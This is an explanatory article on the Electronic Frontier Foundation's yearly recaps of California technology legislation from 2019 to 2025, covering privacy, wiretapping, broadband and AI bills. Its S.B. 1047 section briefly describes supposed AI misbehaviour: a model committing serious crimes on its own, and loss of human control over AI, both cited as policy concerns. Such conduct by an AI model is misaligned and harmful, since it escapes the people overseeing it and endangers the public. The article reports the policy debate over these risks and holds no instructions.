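# Hayley Tsukayama and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's yearly recaps of the California legislature, 2019 to 2025

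## What are these recaps, and who writes them?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American nonprofit that defends privacy, free speech and innovation in digital technology. It brings lawsuits, writes software such as Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers, and lobbies Congress and state legislatures.

Toward the end of each year, EFF publishes recaps on its blog, Deeplinks, that describe the year's bills, how they fared and whether EFF is pleased. Some recaps cover only California, while others cover all the states, including California. California gets this attention because, as Hayley Tsukayama (2023) put it in *California Takes Some Big Steps for Digital Rights*, it often sets the standard for technology law in the rest of the country.

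Tsukayama leads EFF's state work and was previously a journalist. She joined The Washington Post in 2010, straight after a master's degree in Missouri, and covered consumer technology there until she left for EFF about eight years later, as the trade site Talking Biz News reported. In February 2021 her EFF staff page, *Hayley Tsukayama*, gave her title as legislative activist. By June 2022 EFF listed her as senior legislative activist, later as associate director of legislative activism, and then as Director of State Affairs, a post she still holds. In its August 2026 staff list, EFF also listed her as acting Director of Activism, which puts her in charge of one of the organisation's three core program teams.

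Tsukayama works with EFF's legislative team to decide what position to take on state bills and how to explain it in public. She also deals with lawmakers and allied groups. According to EFF's *Annual Report 2020*, she was one of the staff who examined the privacy of contact-tracing apps and "vaccine passports" during the pandemic, and that year's recap covers a fight over a bill on health credentials. In the recaps under her name, she is therefore writing about positions she helped to set.

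### How a bill becomes law in California

Every bill has an author, the legislator who introduces and carries it. Its number begins with A.B. if it started in the Assembly and S.B. if it started in the Senate. Many bills also have a sponsor, an outside group, such as a company or a union, that proposes the bill and works to get it passed. In 2022, Reviver sponsored a bill on the digital license plates it makes, and in 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored S.B. 7, on how employers use AI.

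A bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which each specialise in a subject and hear public testimony. Many of the bills EFF cares about go through the judiciary committees. In 2019, for instance, the Assembly easily passed a set of bills that would have weakened the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's main law on what businesses may do with personal data. The Senate Judiciary Committee stopped them in July, as EFF reported that September.

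Bills that would cost the state money must also get through an Appropriations Committee. In its California recap for 2022, EFF complained that the Senate Appropriations Committee takes no public testimony and had "quietly killed" a biometric privacy bill that EFF sponsored. The committee objected to the cost of the court time that lawsuits would take up, because the bill had a private right of action, a clause that lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. EFF called the argument specious and noted that the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, had advised lawmakers not to mark bills as costly for that reason.

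The bill then goes to a floor vote and, if it passes, repeats the process in the other house. Time can run out at this stage. In 2020 the Senate passed S.B. 1130, a broadband bill, by 30 votes to 9, and the governor supported it. With hours left in the session, the Assembly declined to hear it and gave no explanation to the more than 50 groups that had backed it (EFF, 2020).

The governor, Gavin Newsom since 2019, signs or vetoes the bills that the legislature passes. In 2024 he had until 30 September, a month after the legislature adjourned, and he vetoed nearly 16 percent of some 1,200 bills, according to the news site CalMatters (2024). In 2021 the figure was under 8 percent. His usual reasons are that a bill is bad policy, duplicates existing law or costs too much. More bills fail in the legislature than are vetoed. Of those that went to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee in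 2023 and 2024, 56 percent became law, 37 percent failed at some stage in the legislature, and Newsom vetoed 7 percent.

The California legislature works in two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in an odd-numbered year can become a "two-year bill" and start moving again the next January. If an odd-year recap counts a stalled bill as a win, that win may be temporary. Tsukayama (2025) therefore described December 2025 as halftime in *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature*. That year, EFF sponsored A.B. 1337, a bill on how cities and counties handle personal data. It stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Tsukayama said that EFF would bring it back. She also expected the return of S.B. 690, which EFF had helped to stall and which would loosen the state's wiretapping law.

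### Sponsor, support, oppose, monitor

These words turn up throughout the recaps, and they describe quite different amounts of work and responsibility.

A bill's sponsor is answerable for the idea but does not control the text, which stays with the author and the committees. In 2022, for example, EFF and another nonprofit, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, sponsored the Student Test Takers' Privacy Act, S.B. 1172, which would limit what exam-proctoring companies collect about students. Once it was clear that the private right of action would keep the bill from passing, the bill's author, Senator Richard Pan, agreed to remove it. Both sponsors then withdrew. The bill became law without them, and EFF wrote that it "lacks teeth".

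EFF plays a smaller role when it supports a bill, endorsing one that someone else is leading, usually as one member of a coalition. It supported the 2023 right-to-repair law, S.B. 244, but Tsukayama credited advocates led by the California Public Interest Research Group with pushing it.

EFF opposes bills by writing to lawmakers, working in coalitions and appealing to the public, and it may be seeking an amendment. It opposed Reviver's license plate bill, A.B. 984, because the original text would have allowed GPS trackers in the plates of private cars. The bill's author, Assemblymember Lori Wilson, removed that provision after EFF and other groups objected, and EFF thanked her for it. Sometimes EFF only "raises concerns", and occasionally it takes no position, as with Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that amended the CCPA.

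When EFF monitors a bill, staff follow it through the legislative calendar in case it becomes a threat or an opportunity. Monitoring a bill doesn't commit EFF to anything. When EFF gives a large number for its year in Sacramento, it is counting the bills it monitored.

### The posts from 2019 to 2025

EFF's recaps covering all the states are part of its Year in Review, a series of year-end posts that it calls an annual tradition. The separate California recaps have come out anywhere from September to December. For 2020 and 2021, EFF covered California only in the all-states posts.

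Titles in the table are in italics, and a post whose title is unconfirmed has a description in plain type instead. The byline is "EFF" where no individual author is confirmed. The last column counts the California bills from that year's session that the post identifies by number or name. It excludes older laws mentioned as background and S.B. 4, which a senator filed in December 2020 for the next session.

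| Year | Post | Date | Byline | Scope | California bills named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Post on the defence of the CCPA | September 2019 | EFF | California | 0 |
| 2019 | Year in Review post on the states | End of 2019 | EFF | All states | 6 |
| 2020 | *EFF's Work in State Legislatures* | December 2020 | EFF | All states | 5 |
| 2021 | Year in Review post on the states | End of 2021 | EFF | All states | 2 |
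| 2022 | Post on the 2021–22 session | Mid-December 2022 | EFF | California | 9 |
| 2022 | Year in Review post on the states | End of 2022 | EFF | All states | 7, all of them also in the California post |
| 2023 | *California Takes Some Big Steps for Digital Rights* | 13 October 2023 | Tsukayama | California | 3 |
| 2024 | *Triumphs, Trials, and Tangles* | October 2024 | EFF | California | 10 |
| 2025 | *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature* | 15 December 2025 | Tsukayama | California | 12 |
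| 2025 | *States Take On Tough Tech Policy Battles* | December 2025 | EFF | All states | 0 |

The date of the 2022 California post is an inference. EFF wrote that legislators had taken their oaths "last week", and *Big tests ahead for new Legislature* (Hoeven, 2022) dates the swearing-in to Monday, 5 December.

Tsukayama certainly wrote two of the ten posts. A colleague, Rindala Alajaji, Associate Director of State Affairs, wrote the recap of the 2026 session, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026). The wording of the 2024 post is poor evidence of who wrote it, because EFF's staff evidently reuse each other's paragraphs. The post opens with almost the same sentence as Alajaji's recap and closes with almost the same words as Tsukayama's 2023 post. Authorship matters less because all of these posts use "we" and state EFF's positions.

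The counts in the last column are a bad measure of how busy EFF was. The count for 2021 is low, but that year EFF celebrated a $6 billion state investment in broadband, which EFF (2021) described without giving a bill number. In 2023 Tsukayama named three bills and used one sentence to summarize the others EFF had supported, as measures on health data, reproductive data, immigration status and broadband.

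### What a recap leaves out

In 2024 EFF monitored nearly 100 California bills and named ten of them in the recap, EFF (2024). Even the hundred was a small slice. Legislators introduced 4,821 bills in the 2023–24 session, by a lobbyist's count that the advocacy group Catalyst California (2024) passed on. (The phrase "nearly 100" should not carry much weight either. EFF used it in 2024 for "this session alone", and Alajaji used it again for the whole of 2025 and 2026.)

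It is less clear how EFF chose its ten. In July 2024, during the summer break, EFF published a progress report on seven current bills. Four of them are missing from the October recap. EFF had supported one of the four, S.B. 892, on standards for AI services that the state buys. It had opposed the other three, which covered digital license plates (A.B. 3138), the reporting of intimate images online (S.B. 981) and digital replicas of dead performers (A.B. 1836).

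The recaps also leave out some wins. In July 2025, EFF's Joe Mullin announced that A.B. 412, an AI transparency bill that EFF had fought from the start, would not move forward that year. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) called this "a significant victory". Tsukayama did not mention it in her recap five months later, although she had a passage on the bad bills that EFF had stopped. A bill's absence from a recap is therefore weak evidence that EFF did not care about the bill or that EFF lost.

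Other organisations cover the same ground more fully. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) explained what each of the major new privacy and AI laws of 2025 does in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, published in mid-October by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another nonprofit in the field. They also counted six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed, while Tsukayama named one, S.B. 7. In *California 2025 legislative wrap-up*, written for the privacy profession's trade body, the IAPP, Botero (2025) counted at least 33 bills on privacy and AI, of which the legislature passed 16 and Newsom signed 11. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's official *2025 Legislative Bill Summaries* (2025) run to 174 pages and cover the 380 measures that reached that one committee.

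EFF writes its recaps for supporters. In 2020 it asked California businesses, nonprofits and local officials to sign on in support of S.B. 4. In 2021 it told readers that "our victories are yours, too" and thanked everyone who had phoned or emailed a legislator. The 2019 post ends with a request for donations. The recaps also contain at least one error. The 2025 post calls Jesse Arreguín, who wrote S.B. 524, an assemblymember, but he is a senator.

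EFF is open about its defeats in the recaps, including the loss of both of its sponsored bills in 2022, and usually says why it thinks they happened. There is hardly a better source for what EFF wanted and the reasons it gave in public. The recaps are much less reliable on why bills passed or failed. In 2024, EFF listed S.B. 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, among the "dangerous bills" whose defeat it celebrated. The legislature had passed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it. EFF had opposed it, but nothing in the recap links the veto to EFF's objections.

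## What did EFF want on privacy, and what did it get?

EFF was already making its main privacy demands in 2019. It wanted companies to ask people before selling their data and to collect no more than they need, and it wanted people to be able to sue companies that misuse their data. It never won a general right to sue, and companies can still sell an adult's data unless that person objects. EFF did better at stopping bills that would have weakened existing law. It also won laws that protect one kind of data, such as genetic data, or make an existing right easier to use.

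### Defending the CCPA

The legislature passed the CCPA in June 2018 so that Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy real estate developer, would withdraw a ballot initiative on the same subject. The law took effect in January 2020. It lets Californians find out what personal information a business has about them, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale. A business may not charge people more for using these rights, unless the difference is reasonably related to the value of the data. Only the state Attorney General could enforce the law, but consumers could sue over certain data breaches. EFF (2019) called the CCPA "a good start".

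The year-and-a-half gap gave businesses time to seek changes. On 9 July 2019 the Senate Judiciary Committee heard five bills that the Assembly had already passed. The details below come mainly from *Changing California's privacy law* (2019), in which the security company Malwarebytes describes who supported each bill.

| Bill | What it would have changed | Supporters included | Result on 9 July |
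|---|---|---|---|
| A.B. 1416 | Exempted data that companies give to government programmes, and let them ignore an opt-out when selling data to detect fraud or security threats | Internet Association, TechNet, Symantec | Author withdrew it |
| A.B. 873 | Counted more data as "deidentified", which puts it outside the law | California Chamber of Commerce (sponsor), Internet Association | Failed on a 3–3 vote |
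| A.B. 25 | Took data about employees and job applicants out of the law | Internet Association, TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce | Passed, but for one year only and with a duty to tell employees what the employer collects |
| A.B. 846 | Allowed different prices and service for members of loyalty programmes | Grocers, hotels, restaurants | Passed, with amendments to follow |
| A.B. 1564 | Let online-only businesses take privacy requests by email, without a toll-free number | Internet Association (sponsor), small business groups | Passed, with the phone number kept for businesses with physical shops |

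The businesses mainly argued that the law was too hard to follow. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote A.B. 873, called the existing definition of deidentified data "unworkable". She told the committee that the CCPA had to work for small businesses as well as "our Googles", and that Congress would override it if California got it wrong. She added that Mactaggart's own group was neutral on her bill, according to Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail*.

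EFF and its allies replied that under Irwin's definition a company could track and target people freely as long as it did not attach a real name or a Social Security number. The committee's chair, Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, already thought the CCPA "a pretty weak cup of tea" and did not want to weaken it. She offered a narrower exemption, which would have let a business refuse a deletion request if it could not reasonably link the data to the person asking, did not sell the data and did not use it to identify anyone. Irwin rejected the offer, and her bill failed.

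EFF had said the five bills would have "eviscerated" the CCPA. By the end of the session, the legislature had passed a package of minor amendments that the privacy groups did not oppose, including the reworked A.B. 25 and A.B. 1564. EFF also counted as a win the defeat of S.B. 753, which would have exempted targeted advertising from the right to opt out.

The two bills that EFF wanted, A.B. 1760 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and S.B. 561 by Jackson, failed. Their most important provision would have let consumers sue over violations of the CCPA. The Attorney General's office sided with EFF, even though it would have had to share its power to enforce the law. EFF pointed to strong opposition from technology trade associations. One of them, the Internet Association, spent $176,000 lobbying the legislature in the second quarter of 2019.

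Wicks tried again in 2020 with A.B. 3119, which would have required businesses to get consent before selling data and to collect only what a service reasonably needs. The bill died that May in the Assembly's privacy committee, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2020 California Legislative Session Privacy Recap* (2020).

### The right to sue

Without a private right of action, someone whose data a company has misused can only complain to a public office, which has limited staff and picks its own cases. EFF's legislative principles therefore call for privacy bills to include this right, and both bills it sponsored in 2022 did.

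The biometric bill, S.B. 1189, was modeled on an Illinois law that requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans. It would also have stopped businesses from selling the data, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2022).

EFF acknowledged that the student test-takers' law, S.B. 1172, still "takes some important steps" without the right to sue. But it objected that enforcement would now depend on the workloads and priorities of the Attorney General and of city and county attorneys, and that students would have no say. EFF took its name off the law, which it had proposed, because the right to sue was gone.

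EFF had the better argument about the court costs that stopped S.B. 1189, since the Judicial Council agreed with EFF. The cost to businesses that get sued is a more serious objection, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the fight over S.B. 690, the bill to loosen California's wiretapping law.

That law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, dates from 1967. It lets people sue for $5,000 per violation without proving harm. In 2015 the legislature added a section on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. Lawyers later applied this section to websites, arguing that a visit is an outgoing communication and that software which passes the visitor's internet address to an advertising company is therefore recording "addressing" information. Most federal district courts in California that have considered this theory have accepted that such software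 may be a pen register. No California appeals court has published a ruling on the theory.

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored S.B. 690, counted about 600 lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 some 18 months later. According to the alliance, a one-lawyer firm with a single plaintiff, also a lawyer, targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. For *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law*, Ortiz (2026) interviewed a family that installs solar panels and faced a claim for more than $35,000 over its website.

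The alliance had an interest in making the problem look large. But legislative staff also described the pen register section as "a poster child for abusive lawsuits" in their analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). They didn't think plaintiffs should have to prove harm. They wrote that such a rule would undermine the right to sue, because the harm from a privacy violation often comes long after it.

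EFF objected that S.B. 690 went far beyond these lawsuits. The original text exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the law's bans on wiretapping and secret recording, in criminal as well as civil cases. EFF called the bill the "Corporate Coverup Act". The committee's staff also found the exemption "too blunt" and thought it might protect serious intrusions. They cited, among other examples, a lawsuit by hospital patients against Meta. The patients allege that when they logged in to their hospital's website, Meta's tracking code sent the company their identities and a record of which pages about doctors and medical conditions they viewed.

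Supporters of the bill said the CCPA already governed such tracking. Opponents answered that an opt-out request to a shop may never reach the tracking companies on the shop's website, and that the CCPA gives individuals no way to sue over it.

In May 2025, after objections from EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others, the Senate removed a clause that would have applied the bill to pending lawsuits, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The Senate then passed the bill 35 to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly. EFF reported the stall as a win in December 2025.

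In July 2026 the bill's author, Senator Anna Caballero, agreed to drop the general exemption. The new text ended only private lawsuits over pen registers on websites and apps, but it again covered pending cases, this time those begun within the previous two years. The legislature passed it in August and Newsom signed it on 30 September. People can still sue over the interception or recording of their communications. The Attorney General can still enforce the pen register section, but has so far shown little interest in using the wiretapping law against businesses for what they do online, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026).

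The opponents saved most of the wiretapping law but lost the right to sue under one section of it. The committee's staff expected little effect on people with serious complaints, because they can still use other laws, but privacy groups told Ortiz that the retroactive clause could end major cases against technology companies. Meta, Amazon and Google all backed the bill. EFF will probably have to fight this again. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reported that Newsom, in his signing message, called other parts of the wiretapping law "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants" and urged the legislature to keep working on limits to such lawsuits.

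### Making existing rights easier to use

Tsukayama praised one law in her 2023 recap and another in her 2025 recap for making the CCPA "more user-friendly". Both laws help people use rights they already had.

The Delete Act, S.B. 362 of 2023, covers data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. It lets a person send one deletion request to the state's privacy agency, which forwards it to every registered broker. Brokers have had to honour these requests since 1 August 2026. They have 45 days to comply and must check every 45 days that they have not acquired the data again. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and Mactaggart's group led the campaign for the bill, and EFF supported it. Newsom signed it despite what EFF called "serious pushback from advertisers".

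A year later Senator Scott Wilk proposed S.B. 1076, which EFF helped to defeat. EFF wrote that the bill would have opened loopholes for brokers and caused confusion while the agency was still writing the rules for the deletion system. EFF didn't say in its recap what the loopholes were.

The law on opt-out signals took longer. An opt-out signal is a browser or device setting that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share the user's data. EFF suggested the idea to the Attorney General in March 2019, and it appeared in the draft CCPA regulations that October. By 2024 California was one of about a dozen states where businesses had to obey these signals. But browsers did not have to offer them, so many people could send one only by installing an extension such as EFF's Privacy Badger.

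A.B. 3048 would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include the setting. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He wrote that no major mobile operating system had such an option, and that it was best if "design questions are first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators". EFF replied that he was wrong and that Californians could not wait for companies to act voluntarily.

In 2025 the legislature passed A.B. 566, which applies only to browsers. The vetoed bill was broader, according to Mondaq. Browser makers must now include the setting and explain to the public how it works, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Those that do are not liable if a website ignores the signal. Newsom signed the bill that October along with other privacy bills, and said that "it shouldn't be even harder to take back control of personal data" (Contra Costa News, 2025).

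With phones left out, Newsom's point about mobile operating systems no longer applied. His point about leaving design to developers applies equally to browsers, so phones were probably the real obstacle. In 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the scheme did not cover smartphones and apps, and suggested that the legislature extend it. In the 2025 recap, EFF celebrated A.B. 566 without mentioning that phones had been dropped since the veto.

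### Data that governments hold or want

In 2019 EFF mostly worried about what companies did with data, although it also warned that A.B. 1416 would help companies build databases to sell to the government. Over the following years, the recaps focused more and more on governments.

The change began with the pandemic in 2020, when EFF wanted limits on contact tracing, the effort to find people who had been near someone infected. A.B. 660 would have barred sharing contact-tracing data with anyone except public health bodies. A.B. 1782 would have required consent for contact-tracing apps and deletion of the data within 60 days, and banned GPS tracking. Both bills died in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

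EFF had more success against A.B. 2004, which Newsom vetoed. The bill concerned digital health credentials that would show a person's COVID-19 test result. EFF said it directed the state to set up such a credential and would lay the groundwork for "immunity passports". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which also opposed the bill, described it more mildly, as a working group to explore using blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger, for medical records.

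Newsom also vetoed S.B. 980, a 2020 bill on companies that sell genetic tests to consumers, because it might interfere with laboratories' required reporting of COVID-19 results. Its author, Senator Tom Umberg, returned in 2021 with S.B. 41, which gives customers of companies such as 23andMe more control over how the company shares and keeps their genetic data. Newsom signed it, along with another bill EFF had worked on, A.B. 825, which extended the state's data breach law to genetic data.

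In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in the Dobbs case, and prosecutors in other states might now seek records held in California. In response, EFF supported A.B. 2091, A.B. 1242 and S.B. 107, which all became law. Under these laws, Californian health providers and many companies must refuse when a warrant from another state asks for information about reproductive or gender-affirming care. EFF does not normally campaign on either kind of care. It backed these bills because, it said, nobody should fear a medical procedure because of privacy risks. The same year it supported A.B. 2089, which extended medical privacy law to mental health apps.

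In 2024 EFF focused on California's own agencies. A.B. 518 let counties and other agencies share personal information with the state Department of Social Services, exempt from all state privacy laws, to find people eligible for food assistance. EFF warned that the shared data could include immigration status, tax records and sealed juvenile records. A.B. 2723 dealt with a state database that follows students from early childhood into work. It exempted the project from rules that would have let families find out about the data, refuse consent and correct mistakes. Newsom signed both bills over EFF's objections.

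EFF got one of these reversed within a year. After the federal government began to seek data from food assistance programmes for other purposes, Wicks, who had written A.B. 518, wrote A.B. 593 to undo the data sharing. EFF supported it, along with bills to protect data about sidewalk vendors, users of the state's low-income broadband programme, and people who receive gender-affirming or reproductive care. EFF's 2024 warnings look better in hindsight, though the danger became concrete only when the federal government demanded the data.

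EFF's largest privacy aim was to extend the Information Practices Act of 1977 to local government. The act limits how state agencies use and disclose personal data and lets people see and correct their records, but it does not cover cities, counties or school districts. Newsom vetoed one attempt to extend it, A.B. 2677, in September 2022. EFF did not mention the bill in its recaps for that year. In 2025 EFF and the group Oakland Privacy sponsored another attempt, A.B. 1337. EFF argued that counties now hold far more data than they did in 1977, including health data from vaccine programmes.

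Local governments fought the bill. In a letter posted by the public hospitals' association CAPH (2025), their coalition counted 58 counties, 483 cities, more than 1,000 school districts and county education offices, and about 2,200 special districts that would have to comply. They feared that limits on data sharing would make it harder to get benefits to people quickly. RCRC, which represents rural counties, warned of lawsuits and of lost federal money, because the bill would let agencies share data with the federal government only if state law allowed it. EFF supported the bill partly because it would limit that kind of sharing.

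A.B. 1337 passed the Assembly and stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. On 1 June 2026 its author, Assemblymember Chris Ward, made several concessions. The new rules would not start until 2028, agencies could send people privacy notices every three years instead of every year, and they could share data more freely for safety net programmes. But GovBuddy's *AB 1337* (2026) shows that on 25 June Ward cancelled the bill's hearing in the Senate's new privacy committee. Four days later the committee's chair opened what he called "our final hearing" of the cycle, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). The bill almost certainly died there, because bills cannot carry over from the second year of a session.

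### Broadband and repair

Broadband and the right to repair shared the headlines with privacy for a time and then faded, probably because EFF and its allies had largely won. EFF co-sponsored S.B. 1130, a broadband bill that failed in 2020. A $6 billion programme followed in 2021, which pays for new networks through state construction, grants and low-interest loans, and lets local public bodies build them. The right-to-repair law of 2023, S.B. 244, requires manufacturers to make parts, tools and instructions available for three years for products that cost $50 to $99.99, and for seven years for those that cost $100 or more. It excludes video game consoles. EFF mentioned neither cause in its 2024 California recap. In 2025 broadband returned only as a privacy issue, in the bill to keep the low-income programme's data from immigration officials who have no warrant.

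## How did AI enter the recaps, and which AI bills did EFF back?

AI first appeared in the recaps in 2019, as software that courts use to assess defendants and police use to recognise faces. EFF first named a bill on AI-generated content in 2024. Over the seven years, it named nine California AI bills and backed four. All four dealt with how police, courts or employers use AI on people.

For each year, the count below includes bills from that year's session that EFF cited by number in a recap and that are mainly about face recognition, AI-generated content, AI models or automated decision systems (software that makes or shapes decisions about people). A bill that appears in two recaps for the same year counts once.

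| Year | Count | Bill | Subject | EFF's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | S.B. 36 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Support | Law |
| | | A.B. 1215 | Face recognition in police body cameras | Support | Law |
| 2020 | 1 | A.B. 2261 | Rules for face recognition | Oppose | Failed |
| 2021–2023 | 0 | None | | | |
| 2024 | 4 | S.B. 1047 | Safety of frontier models | Oppose | Vetoed |
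| | | A.B. 1814 | Police use of face recognition matches | Oppose | Failed |
| | | A.B. 2655 | Election deepfakes on online platforms | Oppose | Law |
| | | A.B. 2839 | Distribution of election deepfakes | Oppose | Law, but a judge paused enforcement |
| 2025 | 2 | S.B. 524 | Police reports written with AI | Support | Law |
| | | S.B. 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Support | Vetoed |

EFF also published posts covering all states for 2023 and 2024. The 2023 post has no California AI bills, and the only one in the 2024 post is A.B. 1814, which EFF had already covered.

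The count for 2022 is zero because it excludes EFF's two sponsored bills that year, which covered biometric data and exam-proctoring software. Both subjects often involve AI, but EFF presented the bills as limits on data collection. Including them would bring the count to two.

### Police and courts

Courts use pretrial risk assessment tools when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. The tools use facts about a defendant to estimate how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. S.B. 36 lets courts keep using them but requires agencies to check that their predictions are accurate and to look for different effects by gender, race and ethnicity. It also requires the Judicial Council to publish statistics on how courts use the tools. EFF worked closely on the bill with the office of its author, Senator Bob Hertzberg, and said the statistics would help the public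 evaluate the tools.

EFF was stricter about face recognition, which it wants governments to stop using altogether. In 2019 it celebrated A.B. 1215, by Assemblymember Phil Ting, which banned the technology for three years on cameras that police officers wear or carry. EFF said the ban would give lawmakers and the public time to evaluate the dangers and would keep mass surveillance from becoming normal.

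Because EFF wants a ban, it sometimes prefers no rule to a weak one. In 2020 it opposed A.B. 2261, which would have regulated face recognition along the lines of a Washington state law that EFF had also opposed. EFF feared that the bill would normalise face surveillance of people "where they live and work". Two unions, the Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union, also opposed the bill, as did civil liberties groups.

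The ban on face recognition in body cameras had expired by 2024, when Ting proposed A.B. 1814. Police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database and get possible names. Under the bill, a match could not be the only basis for a warrant. EFF argued that this standard had already failed to prevent false arrests in other states, and that police departments and face recognition vendors already said a match alone could not justify an arrest. It also objected to police searching databases whose contributors never knew this would happen.

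In July 2024, EFF called A.B. 1814 "worse than no regulation". It argued both that the bill would change little and that it would expand police use of the technology. Both can be true if legal approval encourages police to search more often, which is plausible, but EFF offered no evidence for this in either post. Because the bill was defeated, California also did not get even its weak limit on warrants.

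S.B. 524, which EFF supported in 2025, regulates software that drafts police reports. An officer's report can become evidence, so a defendant may need to know which words came from the officer. Police must now disclose when they used AI to write all or part of a report. They must also keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself, along with a record of which officer used the software. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji pointed out that the software sold by Axon, a police equipment company, is designed not to keep first drafts. The law also bars vendors from selling or sharing what police enter into the software.

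### What S.B. 1047 required

S.B. 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first bill in the recaps to regulate the building of AI models. It applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Wiener and the committees changed the text repeatedly. The details here come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the version the committee considered in June.

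Until 2027, the bill would have covered new models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed then. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

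Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol listing the tests the developer would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released it. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass outside audits.

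The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

The part of the bill that EFF liked would have created CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. Few universities or small companies can afford the computing power needed to train a large model.

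### EFF's objections and the replies

EFF's first formal position on S.B. 1047 was softer than its recap suggests. In a letter of 26 March 2024, *S.B. 1047* (2024), Tsukayama told the Senate Judiciary Committee that EFF would "support if amended". She proposed refocusing the bill on the CalCompute cluster, so even then EFF did not want the safety rules. She also wrote that the state should fund the cluster fully, so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with.

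Tsukayama agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems, but she thought the bill's duties were so vague that only the richest companies could afford to work out how to comply. At that point the bill defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without defining either half of the phrase. It also covered threats of "comparable severity" to those on its list, and she asked who would decide what was comparable. She objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions turned out wrong, because they can't control what people do with a model after its release.

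To show how hard it is to build a "safe" model, she borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The example is a good one for everyday fraud, which would fall far below the bill's thresholds, but it is less relevant to a model that can plan an attack on a power grid.

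Tsukayama objected on privacy grounds to the bill's rules for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, give them to the state on request, and be able to shut the training down. She warned that these rules could give the government control over models that people use lawfully.

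The June amendments addressed some of this. An earlier version let developers exempt a model by certifying, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce said this was impossible, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. The committee removed the exemption and made the outside audits mandatory. Developers would still have certified their own compliance every year, and the clause on comparable harms stayed in. In October EFF still described the bill as "built on a shaky self-certification mechanism". It said its concerns applied to the final version, but didn't explain how the audits affected them.

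The committee's staff thought the requirements were "not onerous", because the risk assessments resembled what the big developers already said they did. Senator Wiener made the same point, citing the companies' promises to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. After the veto, his office quoted him as saying that such voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

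### Were the catastrophes speculative?

EFF's broadest objection was that "speculative, long-term, catastrophic outcomes", such as machines taking over the world, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made a similar criticism in a letter to Wiener. The fullest answer is his August 2024 reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill focused on AI that helps people create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid, not on "Terminator" risks. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their own models. He later told KQED that these were "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today".

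The Assembly committee's staff also connected the bill with rogue machines. They praised it as a response to loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", quoting an open letter from AI company employees. The bill itself covered serious crimes that a model commits on its own.

Wiener also denied that the bill crowded out other work. He wrote that California legislators consider bills one at a time and had started the session with more than 50 on AI, about 30 of which were still under consideration. He listed nine, on issues such as deepfakes and discrimination. EFF wanted lawmakers to address present harms but often disliked how they did it, and it opposed three of the nine: the two election deepfake bills in its recap and A.B. 1836, on digital replicas of dead performers.

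The number of other bills is good evidence against the claim that S.B. 1047 stopped lawmakers from acting on present harms, but it doesn't measure how much time or political effort S.B. 1047 took up. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI within 30 days.

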